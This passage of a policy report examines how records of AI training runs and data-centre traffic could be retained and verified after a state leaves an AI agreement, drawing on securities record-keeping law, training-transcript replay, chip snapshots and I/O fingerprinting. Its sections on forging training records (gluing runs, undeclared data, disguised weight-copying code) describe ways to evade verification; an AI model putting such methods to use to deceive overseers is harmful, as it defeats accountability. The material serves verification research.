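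The rule for advisers based outside the United States is closer to the situation of a state that leaves an AI agreement. A foreign adviser must either keep a full copy of its records at an address in the United States or sign an undertaking to send copies to the SEC, at its own expense, within 14 days of each demand. The undertaking also binds the adviser's successors. An adviser must file the address or the undertaking with its application, while it is still seeking registration from the SEC.

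Brokers have less room to rely on foreign law. A branch abroad may keep its own records if the firm agrees to send them to its main office within 36 hours when examiners ask. FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves, says in *SEA Rule 17a-4 and Related Interpretations* (2025) that the host country's laws "shall not in any way encumber" access. That requirement can't change the host country's law, but it puts the risk on the firm, which has to keep the records elsewhere if it can't guarantee access.

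### Protecting records from their owner

A broker keeps records that might be used as evidence against it, so Rule 17a-4 also controls how it stores electronic records. Until 2022, brokers had to use storage that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as WORM ("write once, read many"). The SEC then added an alternative, which its chair explained in *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements*. A firm may now use ordinary storage if its system keeps a time-stamped audit trail from which the original record can be rebuilt.

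The audit trail must show every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it. Suppose an AI data centre followed the same rule, and an engineer changed a log entry from "training run, 8,000 chips" to "weather simulation". The system would keep both versions, the time of the change and the engineer's name. With WORM storage, the engineer could add a second entry but not change the first. An audit trail is more convenient, but it depends on software that the firm runs, and someone with enough control over that software might switch the trail off. The rule is meant to limit this risk by requiring the system to check automatically that it is storing records completely and accurately.

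Like a hash commitment, neither method detects an entry that was false from the start. Securities regulators can look for false entries by comparing a firm's records with those of the other party to each trade, but a verifier of AI training would often lack a second set of records. If a broker invents a sale or leaves one out, its books won't match those of the buyer, the exchange or the clearing house. A company that trains a model on its own chips has no such counterparty, and the nearest equivalents are the chip manufacturer and the electricity supplier. If the company rents its chips, the cloud provider is another.

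The rule also requires a backup system holding a second set of records, or another arrangement that keeps the records available if the first system fails. The same firm may own both sets and keep them in the same country, so the backup protects better against accidents than against deliberate action by the firm.

The firm must also file a signed promise with the organisation that examines it. The signatory must be a senior manager or an independent outsider, and must have access to the records. They promise to give regulators the information they need, and must download any record the firm fails to download. Before the 2022 changes, the signatory had to be an outsider. A manager who signs may appoint up to two officers and three specialists to help but remains bound by the promise.

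A company that stores a broker's records must generally file its own undertaking to let the SEC examine them. A cloud company may file a weaker undertaking if the broker can reach its records without the company's help. The company then promises to assist the SEC within its ability and not to obstruct it. It promises the same to any trustee appointed to liquidate the broker, so access can continue after the broker's managers have gone.

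*Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules*, by the securities industry's trade association, SIFMA, calls for abolishing the outsiders' undertaking. The law firm Gibson Dunn summarises the reasons: cloud providers often cannot open their clients' data, many refuse to sign the undertaking, and brokers have therefore avoided some of the more secure services. SIFMA adds that the SEC can already compel brokers to produce their records. This argument is convincing for a broker that is still in business, but much less so for one that has shut down, because the storage company may be the only party left to ask.

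### Enron: shredding before the subpoena

Retention periods do little to stop a company that suspects investigators are coming from destroying papers that no rule covers. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron, which went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and losses. Andersen's policy was to keep a central file of final papers for each audit and discard drafts and notes. The policy also required staff to stop destroying papers about a client once the firm learned of litigation or a subpoena concerning that work.

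In October 2001 Andersen officials told employees to follow the firm's document retention policy, although the firm knew that an SEC investigation was imminent, according to SCOTUSblog's *Decision in Arthur Andersen v. United States*. Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *Project Corporate Counsel* reports that a partner urged 89 employees, ten of them from the Enron team, to comply with the policy. Enron told Andersen on 19 October that the SEC had begun an inquiry, but Andersen employees kept shredding documents until the SEC's subpoena arrived on 8 November.

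Prosecutors called the policy a pretext. They had evidence that many employees had not known about it and that the Enron team had rarely followed it before, according to Mondaq's *Arthur Andersen's Victory*. They charged the firm under a law against corruptly persuading others to destroy documents to keep them out of an official proceeding. A jury convicted Andersen in June 2002.

The Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction on 31 May 2005 because the trial judge's instructions had let the jury convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong or had a particular proceeding in mind. The Court called it "striking how little culpability the instructions required" (quoted in eDiscovery Law's *Supreme Court Overturns Arthur Andersen’s Conviction for Destroying Enron-Related Documents*, 2005). It did not rule that the shredding was lawful. By the time of the decision,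 the firm had shrunk from 28,000 employees to about 200, according to LawFuel's *Did Arthur Andersen take a bad rap for tossing documents*.

Congress had changed the law in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 802 makes it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to destroy, alter or falsify a record with intent to obstruct a matter that a federal agency handles. It expressly covers acts "in relation to or contemplation of" such a matter. The same section required auditors to keep audit papers, for a period the SEC later set at seven years. Neither provision applied to Andersen, because it shredded its documents before the Act was passed.

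Some lawyers thought the Andersen ruling would weaken the new crime as well. Law Journal Newsletters (2005) suggested that it might force a narrower reading of Sarbanes-Oxley. But in 2011 the federal appeals court in New York held in *United States v. Gray* that prosecutors need not prove an investigation existed or was even likely.

Prosecutors must still prove intent. A data-centre operator that continues its long-standing practice of deleting logs after 90 days would probably commit no crime under Section 802 unless it kept the schedule running in order to defeat an inquiry. Under a fixed retention period, the same deletion is a breach whatever the motive. But a retention duty with only modest fines may not stop someone who has a serious violation to hide. If a log would expose a breach carrying $500 million in penalties, a firm would save money by losing the log and paying a $20 million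 fine. American law combines retention duties with criminal penalties for intentional destruction, and the threat of prison can deter the individual who would delete the log even when deletion would save the firm money.

### Fines for missing messages

Between fiscal years 2022 and 2025, the SEC brought 95 cases against firms that had failed to preserve business messages, many of them sent from employees' own phones. The penalties came to $2.3 billion, or about $24 million a case, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). FINRA also fines firms, usually much less. It fined the broker-dealer Benjamin Edwards $750,000, Mondaq's *Dance Like No One Is Watching* reports. The firm had banned texting about business but had no procedure for checking whether staff obeyed. An AI company could have the same weakness if its logs covered the official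 job scheduler but engineers had another way to start jobs on the chips.

The SEC's present leadership regards the cases as a mistake. In the statement on the 2025 results, it said the cases had identified no direct harm to investors and had misallocated the agency's resources. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule* (2026) reported that the agency had scheduled two proposals on record-keeping for October. One would clarify or remove the broker rule's requirement to keep messages about a firm's "business as such", a phrase the SEC has never defined. Corso's *SEC Eyes Updates To Recordkeeping Rules For Advisers* (2026) reported on 30 November that the SEC had told the White House it could soon propose easier rules for advisers as well.

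The duty remains in force. In a case against Arete Wealth Management, a federal judge in Illinois refused to dismiss claims over unpreserved messages, despite the firm's argument that the rule was too vague. The court wrote, "As of now, the rules say what they say" (quoted in Choe and Patrone, 2026, *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss*).

When a record is missing, nobody can check what it would have shown, so a regulator that punishes only proven harm will rarely punish the loss of evidence. The SEC's critics do have a point that a missing text message usually harms nobody. An AI verifier would face the same pressure from critics, particularly if most missing logs resulted from carelessness. It could reduce that pressure by limiting the record-keeping duty to a short list of records that bear directly on compliance. The broker rule covers every message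 about the business, which is a large part of why firms found it so hard to obey.

### Retention periods in AI law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest retention rules for *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control medical devices. Under Article 18, the provider must keep the technical documentation, quality control records and any outside assessors' decisions for ten years after it puts the system on the market. Under Article 19, it must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use such systems. These logs record how the finished system operates, not how the developer trained it.

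Article 18 also covers a provider, or its representative in the EU, that goes bankrupt or ceases its activity before the ten years are over. Each member state decides how the documentation will stay available to the authorities, so there could be 27 different rules. A closing American adviser must report where it has stored its files, but Article 18 does not require this of the company. Article 19, which covers logs, has no provision for bankruptcy or closure.

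None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July, postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety checks under other EU laws, such as medical devices.

The Act's rules for *general-purpose* models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025 and are more relevant to a cap on training. The developer's documentation must state how much computing the training used, and the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". A developer based outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it, who keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model's release. This is the closest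 AI law comes to an escrow copy held abroad. The copy includes the developer's own figure for the computing used, but not the logs needed to check it.

The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, adds detail for developers that choose to sign it. Signatories keep each version of a model's documentation until ten years after its release, and their safety documentation for at least ten years. They keep data on serious incidents for at least five years.

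New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, ended up with a weaker record-keeping duty than its sponsors wanted. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to keep their safety test results, in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, for as long as a model was in use plus five years. Amendments in 2026 rewrote the act to follow California's SB 53, which requires a developer that blacks out part of a published safety document to keep the full text for five years. SB 53 does not specify when the five years begin, and North Korea's safeguards agreement has the same omission.

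| Rule | Records | Minimum period | If the firm closes or leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 17a-4 (brokers) | Trades, ledgers, messages | Six or three years | Duty runs on |
| Rule 204-2 (advisers) | Most business records | Five years | Duty runs on, and the firm reports the address |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation | Ten years after release | Each member state sets the conditions |
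| AI Act, high-risk systems | Operating logs | Six months | No specific rule |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation | Ten years after release | A foreign developer's EU representative holds a copy |
| SB 53 | Full text of redacted documents | Five years | No specific rule |

The EU requires developers to keep the documents they write about themselves for long periods, but machine-made logs can be deleted after six months. That may suit a product safety law, where an authority mostly needs to know how a maker designed a system, but an AI agreement would need the longer periods for the logs. In the earlier example, an engineer reports in February 2036 that her company broke a training cap in mid-2034. A log kept for only six months would have been deleted about a year before her report.

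The EU's duties also begin only when a developer puts a model on the market, so a company that trained a model in secret and kept it for its own use abroad would not have to maintain a file. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, which are among those a rival state would most want to check.

### Where a state differs from a firm

All these duties depend on a court that still has power over someone after the firm has left. When a broker gives up its registration, its former managers and bank accounts usually remain in the United States. The SEC can subpoena the managers, a judge can fine them for ignoring the subpoena, and prosecutors can charge anyone who destroys the records. When a state leaves an AI agreement, its courts, its police and most of the people who hold the records leave with it. The state could also order them to refuse requests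 from abroad.

US regulators have already struggled to get audit papers held in China. Chinese companies sell shares in New York, but Chinese law barred their auditors from giving the papers to foreign regulators without permission. In January 2014 an SEC administrative judge ordered the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting firms suspended from auditing US-listed companies for six months. The suspension never took effect, and the affiliates settled a year later for $500,000 each. American inspectors still could not examine the auditors' work freely.

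In December 2020 Congress passed a law to expel companies from American exchanges if inspectors could not check their auditors for three years in a row. China agreed to inspections in August 2022, and that December the American audit regulator announced that it had obtained complete access. The threat of losing a market that Chinese companies wanted apparently secured this access after legal proceedings against the auditors had failed to do so.

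Members of an AI agreement could put similar pressure on companies in a state that has left by denying them access to members' cloud services, chips or customers unless they keep their old logs and show them on request. This would work best against a company with large foreign sales. It would do little against a government laboratory, or against a company whose government had already accepted the loss of foreign trade as a consequence of leaving.

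The wording of the securities rules carries over to states more easily than the means of enforcing them. An AI agreement can start the retention period on the date of each record, so that it runs the same way regardless of which state leaves or when. It can require a departing state to report where its records are and who is responsible for them. The other members can also require a copy abroad or a binding undertaking as a condition of joining, as the SEC does with foreign advisers, instead of asking for one during a crisis.

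An agreement could also require each member to write the retention duty into its own national law, with penalties for companies and individuals. The duty would then not lapse automatically when the state left the agreement. A government that wanted the logs destroyed would have to repeal the statute or openly ignore it, and the other members would probably notice. Repeal might be quick, since Iran's parliament needed only days in December 2020 to pass a law ordering the government to cut back inspections. Even a short delay would give a verifier some warning, and give a company's lawyers a reason to tell staff to keep the files until the law changed.

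## Training-run records that an inspector can replay

A verifier usually has no independent records to compare with a developer's training records, but it can re-run part of the training and check the result against them. Training is a computation, so the same starting point, data and settings should lead to almost the same result. Such a check is possible years later if the developer has kept enough detail.

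### What the record contains

A model is essentially a long list of numbers, its *weights*. Training begins with random weights and adjusts them in many small steps, each using one batch of data. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model), uses the name *training transcript* for a record that is detailed enough to repeat those steps. It contains:

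- the training data, in the order in which the developer used it;
- the code and settings, such as how far each step may move the weights;
- the *random seeds*, short numbers from which a computer generates seemingly random choices, such as the starting weights;
- saved states of the weights at regular intervals.

This adds little work for the developer. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) asks developers only to set the data order and starting weights in a prescribed way and to store the seeds.

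In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed testing such a record by replay to settle disputes over who owns a model. Shavit adapted the idea to agreements between states, where cheating is harder to prevent. A thief who claims to own a model gains little if faking the record costs more than training the model, but a government hiding a forbidden run might be willing to pay twice the cost of the run.

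### Replaying one segment

To test the stretch between saved states 412 and 413, the verifier loads state 412 onto similar chips, runs the recorded code on the recorded data, and compares the outcome with state 413. Choi and colleagues measure the mismatch as

error = distance between the replayed and recorded end states ÷ average distance the weights moved during the segment.

The error is the distance between the two end states divided by the average distance the weights moved in the replay and the record. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two sets of weights. If the weights moved by 10 units in both, and the end states are 0.2 apart, the error is 2%. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below a tolerance, which is set slightly above the normal variation between honest repetitions to limit both false accusations and room for cheating.

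Replaying everything is unrealistic. Choi and colleagues point out that a government doing so would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. It can replay a random sample instead. If a share *p* of the segments is false and the verifier replays *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

the same formula as for missing chips on a register. Suppose that a record has 1,000 equal segments and 100 of them are false. Replaying 30 gives a chance of 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, for 3% of the original computing. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, this would take 1,000 chips just under nine days at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each.

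Sampling is much less effective when only a few segments are false. Replaying the same 30 segments has a 26% chance of catching a false one if there are 10, and a 3% chance if there is only one. To reach 95% with 10 false segments, the verifier would have to replay about 300, using 30% of the original compute.

A developer can hide most of a training run's computing by falsifying only one segment of the record, the one that joins two runs. It declares the early part of one run, secretly trains another model for much longer, and presents the late part of that second run as the continuation of the first. Baker and colleagues warn that random replay would probably miss such a "glued" record, so the verifier also needs tests that take little enough computing to run on every segment.

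### Catching forged records

Choi and colleagues based one such test on the fact that a model predicts text it has recently trained on better than comparable text it has never seen. They measure this *memorisation* as the model's average prediction error on unseen text minus its error on a piece of training text. In an honest record, memorisation of a segment's data peaks at the saved state immediately after that segment, and then fades. A verifier can check this by running the saved states on a small sample of the data, which takes much less computation than training.

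They tried it on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens (word fragments) while saving its state 18 times. They also used published records of models with up to a billion weights. With 1% of the training data as the sample, the tests added 1.3% to the computing cost of the original run. The researchers then tried to fool their own tests:

| Forgery | What the developer does | Result in the 2023 experiments |
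|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins the records of two runs | The weights jump at the join, and the model shows no memorisation of the data from before it |
| Interpolation | Invents saved states that smooth out the jump | The invented states fail the memorisation test |
| Data subtraction | Claims to have used more data than it did | The memorisation test flags even small omissions, which replay could confirm |
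| Data addition | Trains on extra data without reporting it | The memorisation test misses it, but an unusually large weight change marks the segment, and replay exposes it |
| Data addition on a modest scale, in few segments | As above, but less of it | The tests do not detect it |

Data addition is the forgery that matters most for a cap on training, because a developer can use it to understate a run's computing. It is also the forgery that the memorisation test cannot detect, since a verifier cannot check whether a model has memorised data the verifier has never seen. Choi and colleagues add that a developer could keep the weight change at a normal size by skipping some declared data while adding undeclared data, though the subtraction test might then flag the segment.

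These experiments used small models. A model with a trillion weights is about 8,000 times the size of that GPT-2. Memorisation grew stronger with size in the models the researchers tested, which is encouraging, but it seemed weaker near the end of training, when the steps become smaller. The researchers present their tests as a starting point and do not claim to have proved them secure.

A forger could also work backwards from a finished model to find an innocent-looking training history that leads to it. Most crudely, the forger could claim that the finished weights were the random starting weights, so no training took place. A subtler method is to design or reorder data so that each training step moves the weights towards the finished ones.

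Choi and colleagues block both by computing the random seed from the data itself. The developer hashes every item in the dataset, joins the hashes with a short number of its choice, and hashes the result to get the seed. Public formulas then turn the seed into the starting weights and the data order. Changing a single character in the dataset completely changes the weights and the order, so a forger can't design data for a particular moment in training. The verifier can recompute the seed from the hashes without seeing the data.

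This defence does not work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. The developer cannot hash the data at the start because the model has not generated it yet. This gap is serious, since developers now use reinforcement learning heavily for their leading models. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could instead check whether the developer generated the data in a way that would help a forger, but do not offer a tested method.

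They also consider forgeries hidden in the code. A developer could submit a "training" program that copies finished weights out of a disguised part of the data, and replay would reproduce the result perfectly. They suggest requiring the code to have the standard structure of training, with separate parts for measuring the error, calculating the adjustment and applying it. The verifier could then run those parts itself and substitute its own version of the calculation.

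Methods for spotting forgeries will probably improve, which is a reason to keep records for a long time. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could store programs securely and analyse them again later, which might deter a developer even if current tests are weak. Shavit adds that the verifier can keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does, so a forger has to commit to a record without knowing all the checks it must pass.

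A state that leaves an agreement gains an advantage over members in forging training records. While the agreement is in force, the verifier may know roughly what all the declared chips are doing, which limits the computing available for forgery. Once the state has left, it can use every chip it owns to construct a false history, and it can take as long as it likes.

### Fixing the record before exit

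Hash commitments remove most of that advantage if the developer sends the hashes while the state is still a member. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long whatever the size of the file, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Every time the developer saves a checkpoint, it sends the verifier hashes of the checkpoint and of the data used since the previous one, and the verifier records the date.

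Take the earlier example of the engineer who reports a 2034 breach after her state has left. The verifier already has the 2034 hashes. It asks for saved states 412 and 413 and the data between them, and recomputes their hashes:

- If the hashes match, the files are the ones that the developer held in 2034, and the verifier can test them by replay.
- If a hash does not match, the developer has changed the file or is offering a different one. The verifier can prove this to the other members, though it can't recover the original.
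- If the developer has deleted the files, the verifier learns nothing about their contents.

The hash does not prove that the files ever existed, because a developer could send 32 random bytes. If the files have been deleted, the verifier cannot replace them by repeating the training, because a repetition rarely matches the original in every digit and so would usually have a different hash. The verifier therefore needs the saved states to replay the run, and can use the hash only to check whether they are the right ones.

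After an exit, a hash commitment is useful only if the duties to keep and produce the files are still in force.

The date of the commitment limits what it can prove. Shavit suggests that the developer commit to its settings and data at the start of training, before anyone knows how the weights will develop. If a state sends all its hashes in the last week of its notice period, the hashes rule out later edits but not forgeries finished before they were sent.

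Choi and colleagues mention a *Merkle tree*, which combines hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash remains. For 1,000 saved states, the verifier could store that single hash instead of 1,000. To prove that one file belongs to the set, the developer supplies only that file and ten other hashes, one for each level of the tree.

Hashes can leak a little information. A verifier that suspects a developer of using a particular public dataset can hash its own copy and look for a match. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each file before hashing it, as long as it keeps the number as carefully as the file.

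### Chips that record their own memory

The hashes described so far all come from the developer, but Shavit also proposed that the chips produce some themselves. In a large run, the model is too big for any one chip, so each chip holds part of the weights in its memory. At random moments, the chip's built-in software would pause the work, copy that part to storage, and hash it. If the timing were predictable, the developer could load harmless weights just before each snapshot.

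The developer must later supply a training transcript that leads to the snapshot. Making a false transcript fit is hard, because each part of the snapshot contains millions or billions of numbers. The verifier can also use the snapshots to discover runs the developer did not report, because a chip would hold a hash that matches no transcript.

Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. For a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by a developer with 100,000 chips, Shavit calculates that 771 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of detecting the run within a month of its end. He assumes one snapshot per chip every ten days. This estimate applies to runs that reach at least twice the limit, because snapshots taken before a run reaches the limit cannot show a violation.

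He describes two places to keep the hashes, and the choice would affect which records the verifier still has after the state leaves. A chip can store them in its own permanent memory, which suits a data centre with no outside connection. The hashes would then stay in the country, as the IAEA's camera recordings did in Iran. Or the chip can sign each hash, send it to a server that the verifier trusts, and wait for an acknowledgement before it resumes work. The verifier then has a copy that the state cannot remove.

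Many chips already in use lack the security features that Shavit's design needs. A state with unlimited physical access to a chip can probably defeat those features, and Shavit relies on inspectors to notice the damage. He also found no simple way for a chip to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the state lets the verifier monitor.

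For the near term, Scher and Thiergart prefer to put a separate secure processor beside each AI chip, inside a box that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the developer's records. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2026 *Summary* of their work still lists secure chips and trusted computing facilities as research priorities.

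### Storing the files

The verifier could hold the saved states as well as their hashes, but the difference in size is enormous. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each:

| What the holder keeps | Size |
|---|---|
| One saved state | 2 terabytes |
| 1,000 saved states | 2 petabytes |
| The hashes of 1,000 saved states | 32 kilobytes |
| The saved states needed for 30 replays | Up to 120 terabytes |

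An exact replay also needs the running averages that the training software uses to calculate each step. Saving them roughly triples the total file size if the run uses Adam, a common training method.

Even so, storage is cheap compared with training. Baker and colleagues assume a two-terabyte drive costs $90, so 2 petabytes would cost $90,000, not counting spare copies and replacement drives. They also assume a chip rents for $2 an hour, so the 6.9 million chip-hours in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $14 million.

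Secrecy is the greater problem. The last saved state is the finished model, and whoever holds it can run it without paying for the training. Many of the states saved late in training would be nearly as useful. Few governments would give a full set of saved states to a rival, or to an international body that a rival might penetrate.

A smaller escrow copy might be acceptable. When a state gives notice that it is leaving, the verifier could choose 30 segments at random from the list of hashes it already holds, and the state would place the matching files, which would fit on 60 drives, in a sealed store abroad. The state could not substitute innocuous files made up for the sample, because they would not match the earlier hashes. It would want to encrypt the files, though, and if it alone held the key, it could make the copies useless by destroying the key.

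Training data raises a separate difficulty because it may include other people's secrets. Baker and colleagues mention medical records and classified intelligence, and note that merely storing such material creates a risk of leaks and may conflict with data protection law. The problem is worse for the prompts that users type into a finished model, which a developer has less reason of its own to keep. Some AI companies let customers choose to have none of their data stored. The appendix lists five ways to reduce the risk, none of which the authors wrote with withdrawal in mind:

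| Option from Baker and colleagues | Effect after a state leaves |
|---|---|
| Exempt people and firms that own only small amounts of data | The verifier has only their word, and may no longer be able to reach them |
| Let data owners keep their own logs and submit them on request | The records have many holders, most of them under the departing state's law |
| Keep the data for a short time, perhaps days | Nothing remains to check |
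| Store the data securely, encrypted or in the owner's own country | The data survives, but the state controls access |
| Store only a small random sample | Less sensitive material to protect, and a copy abroad is more realistic |

Short storage periods work when inspectors check records continuously, but they are incompatible with a ten-year retention duty. Random samples seem the most promising option for checks after a state leaves the agreement. The developer must not choose the sample, so one proposal is for it to send hashes of all the data and let the verifier pick from them without seeing the contents. Storing usage data would add an estimated 0.01% or less to the cost of running the model, so cost would not be a reason to refuse.

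The law might also require a developer to erase someone's personal data from a training set. This would make a single hash of the whole set useless, but if the developer had hashed each item separately, an inspector could still replay the segments that did not use the erased data.

### Repeating a computation years later

The same program usually gives slightly different results each time it runs on AI chips, even if no one tampers with it. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order in which a chip adds them can change the last digits. Graphics processors, the most common AI chips, run faster if they can vary that order. In training, each step starts from the result of the one before, so small differences build up.

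Choi and colleagues found that honest repetitions varied little in their experiments compared with the effect of adding undeclared data. Replaying one segment at a time also helps, because each replay starts from a recorded state. But a verifier has to allow some tolerance, which could hide very small changes to the weights, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use such changes to plant a hidden behaviour in a model. Changes that small would not conceal a large amount of extra training.

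AI computations can be repeated exactly, with some trade-offs. Baker and colleagues list six reasons a finished model's answers can vary: deliberate randomness, the way the system groups requests, the order of additions, numbers too large for their format, different rounding rules, and hardware faults. They found a remedy for each, such as doing the arithmetic in whole numbers. Training is harder to control, but they note that Google trained its first Gemini model on infrastructure that gave fully repeatable results.

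Replay becomes harder as records age. Replaying a 2034 run in 2044 would require the original software and chips similar to the originals, which might be long out of production. Shavit suggests a separate testing facility for each type of chip but concedes that these could be difficult to maintain. Choi and colleagues add that a verifier may be unable to obtain a developer's proprietary chips. An agreement with a long retention period would therefore have to cover chips and software as well as files. The verifier could keep a few hundred working chips of each major type, and developers could store a complete copy of their software with each record.

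Choi and colleagues also suggest that the developer could re-run a chosen segment on its own machines and save checkpoints more often, so the verifier would have much shorter pieces to check. This works well with a cooperative member, but a state that has left the agreement might refuse or might no longer have the old chips.

### Checking without seeing

The 2023 tests assumed that the verifier could see the data, code and weights and would keep them secret. Rival states would not accept those conditions. Scher and Thiergart consider the need for code access a major drawback of replay. They compare the sensitivity of such material, in a future where governments run AI projects, to that of the location of nuclear weapons.

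Shavit sets out how a small, jointly trusted facility with no outside connection could test the files in secret:

1. During training, the developer gives the verifier only hashes of its data, settings and saved states.
2. The verifier chooses which segments to test and enters their hashes into the facility.
3. The developer brings the matching files. The facility hashes them and confirms that they are the ones the developer committed to.
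4. The facility replays the segments and checks the record against the agreement's rules, such as a limit on total computing.
5. It reports only whether the record passed, and keeps no copy of the files.

The verifier must be sure that the facility computes correctly, and the developer that it leaks nothing. Cryptographic methods could in principle give both assurances without a shared facility, but Shavit judged them far too slow for training large models. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that a mutually trusted data centre was one to six years away.

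A withdrawing state could close the facility if it were on that state's territory. If it were in a neutral country, the state would have to agree to send its files there, though the 120 terabytes for 30 replays would fit in a suitcase. The parties would also need to build the facility before any state withdraws, since they are unlikely to agree on the design of a shared computer while one of them is leaving.

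### Runs that the developer never declared

If a state keeps every transcript, the hashes match, and all the replayed segments pass, the verifier has good evidence that the declared runs happened as described, but it still doesn't know whether there were other runs. Shavit notes that companies could publish hashed transcripts of their large runs without proving that they had not also trained undisclosed models.

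Compute accounting, which checks how much of the chips' time went to verified work, can narrow this gap. But Scher and Thiergart note that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory. A run whose transcript amounts to 10²⁵ FLOP may have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the chips, and a developer could exaggerate this overhead to hide other work. Baker and colleagues describe other ways to inflate the total, such as claiming to have carried out the same run several times or adding calculations to the submitted code that the chips never performed.

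Shavit's proposed memory snapshots would help with registered chips, but they depend on hardware that most data centres do not have. Until that hardware is common, the verifier would need a measurement of chip activity that does not come from the developer, such as a record of the data passing through the site's network connections.

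## Usage logs fingerprinted at the data centre's boundary

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and hash the data passing in either direction. The verifier would receive only the hashes. The operator would keep the data "for as long as the agreement requires" and produce parts of it on request. If the verifier stored the hashes abroad, a withdrawing state could not erase them.

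The design is for data centres where finished models answer customers' requests. The device is meant to stop the operator from getting a secretly trained model out unnoticed, but it would not prevent the training itself because it cannot detect what the chips are doing. Once the state leaves, it can disconnect the device and copy the model out. The logs would still help to show whether the chips had time for a secret training run. If the operator can prove that its traffic came from declared work, and that this work kept the chips busy, there was no capacity left for one.

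### From a customer's question to a hash

Suppose a data centre answers a customer's question in June 2034, and its state leaves the agreement on 1 January 2036. Equipment at the edge of the site decrypts the question and passes it to the fingerprinting device, which overwrites addressing details that could carry hidden signals, evens out the timing and hashes the contents. The question then goes to the chips, and the answer leaves through the same device.

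The device makes one hash for each group of network packets. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, a group contains 150 packets, and each packet carries one token. If one answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The next hash starts with the remaining 40. The operator therefore has to keep both the text and an index of which questions and answers belong to each hash.

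Neither side has to trust hardware that the other controls. The verifier's processor computes the hashes, and the operator's equipment controls when they leave, so the processor cannot leak information through their timing. Optical splitters, which copy a light signal onto a second fibre, let the operator confirm that the verifier receives only hashes, and let the verifier's processor confirm that the operator has not altered them. Both sides record when each hash arrives.

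### A challenge after exit

When the engineer in the earlier example reports the 2034 breach, the verifier picks hashes from those months at random and asks for the data behind them. For the first hash in the example, the operator must produce two questions, two answers and the index. It sends them to a confidential test facility like the one Shavit proposed for training records. The facility then takes three steps:

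1. It rebuilds the 150 packets and hashes them. A match shows that this text crossed the boundary in 2034.
2. It runs the declared model on the questions and compares the answers with the stored ones.
3. It checks whether the agreement allowed the work.

The second step, re-running the declared model, is meant to catch an operator that sends out filler from a stored file so its chips look busy while they train a secret model. The hashes would match, but the declared model would not give the same answers.

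As with training runs, an exact replay needs the original software and random seeds. For usage logs, the operator must also record which requests the chips processed together and how the chips divided the work. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the facility could simulate the 2034 chips in software if they are no longer available, though the research they cite has simulated only individual parts of a chip. The verifier would then not need to keep obsolete machines, but the simulation would probably be slow.

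By the usual sampling formula, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of detecting an operator that has misreported 0.1% of its records, however much traffic the site handles. Checking compliance with a training cap would take far fewer. At the speed assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses about 0.8% of a year's chip time at a site with 100,000 chips. If false records made up the same share of the log, about 380 challenges would give a 95% chance of finding one. Random challenges test only the work that the operator declared, so the verifier would still need compute accounting to find unexplained chip time.

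### What the archive would cost

The storage estimate assumes 100,000 Nvidia chips of the generation that includes the H100, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. Every token leaves in its own packet, wrapped in about 200 bytes of formatting. The site would send out 40 gigabytes a second, or 1,260 petabytes (1.26 million terabytes) a year. With one 32-byte hash for each packet, the verifier would receive another 200 petabytes a year. Cankaya and colleagues price a 28-terabyte drive at €500, so a year of the operator's data would fill 45,000 drives costing €22.5 million.

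They call this a pessimistic upper bound because it assumes no compression and very wasteful packaging. An operator could strip out the formatting and rebuild it when challenged. At about three bytes per token, the answers would then take up only 19 petabytes a year. But the estimate treats the questions as negligible, and if they were 20 times as long as the answers, they would add about 380 petabytes.

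| Retention period | Operator's data, as in the estimate | Operator's data, without formatting | Verifier's hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | €22.5 million | €7 million | €3.6 million |
| 5 years | €112.5 million | €35 million | €18 million |
| 10 years | €225 million | €71 million | €36 million |

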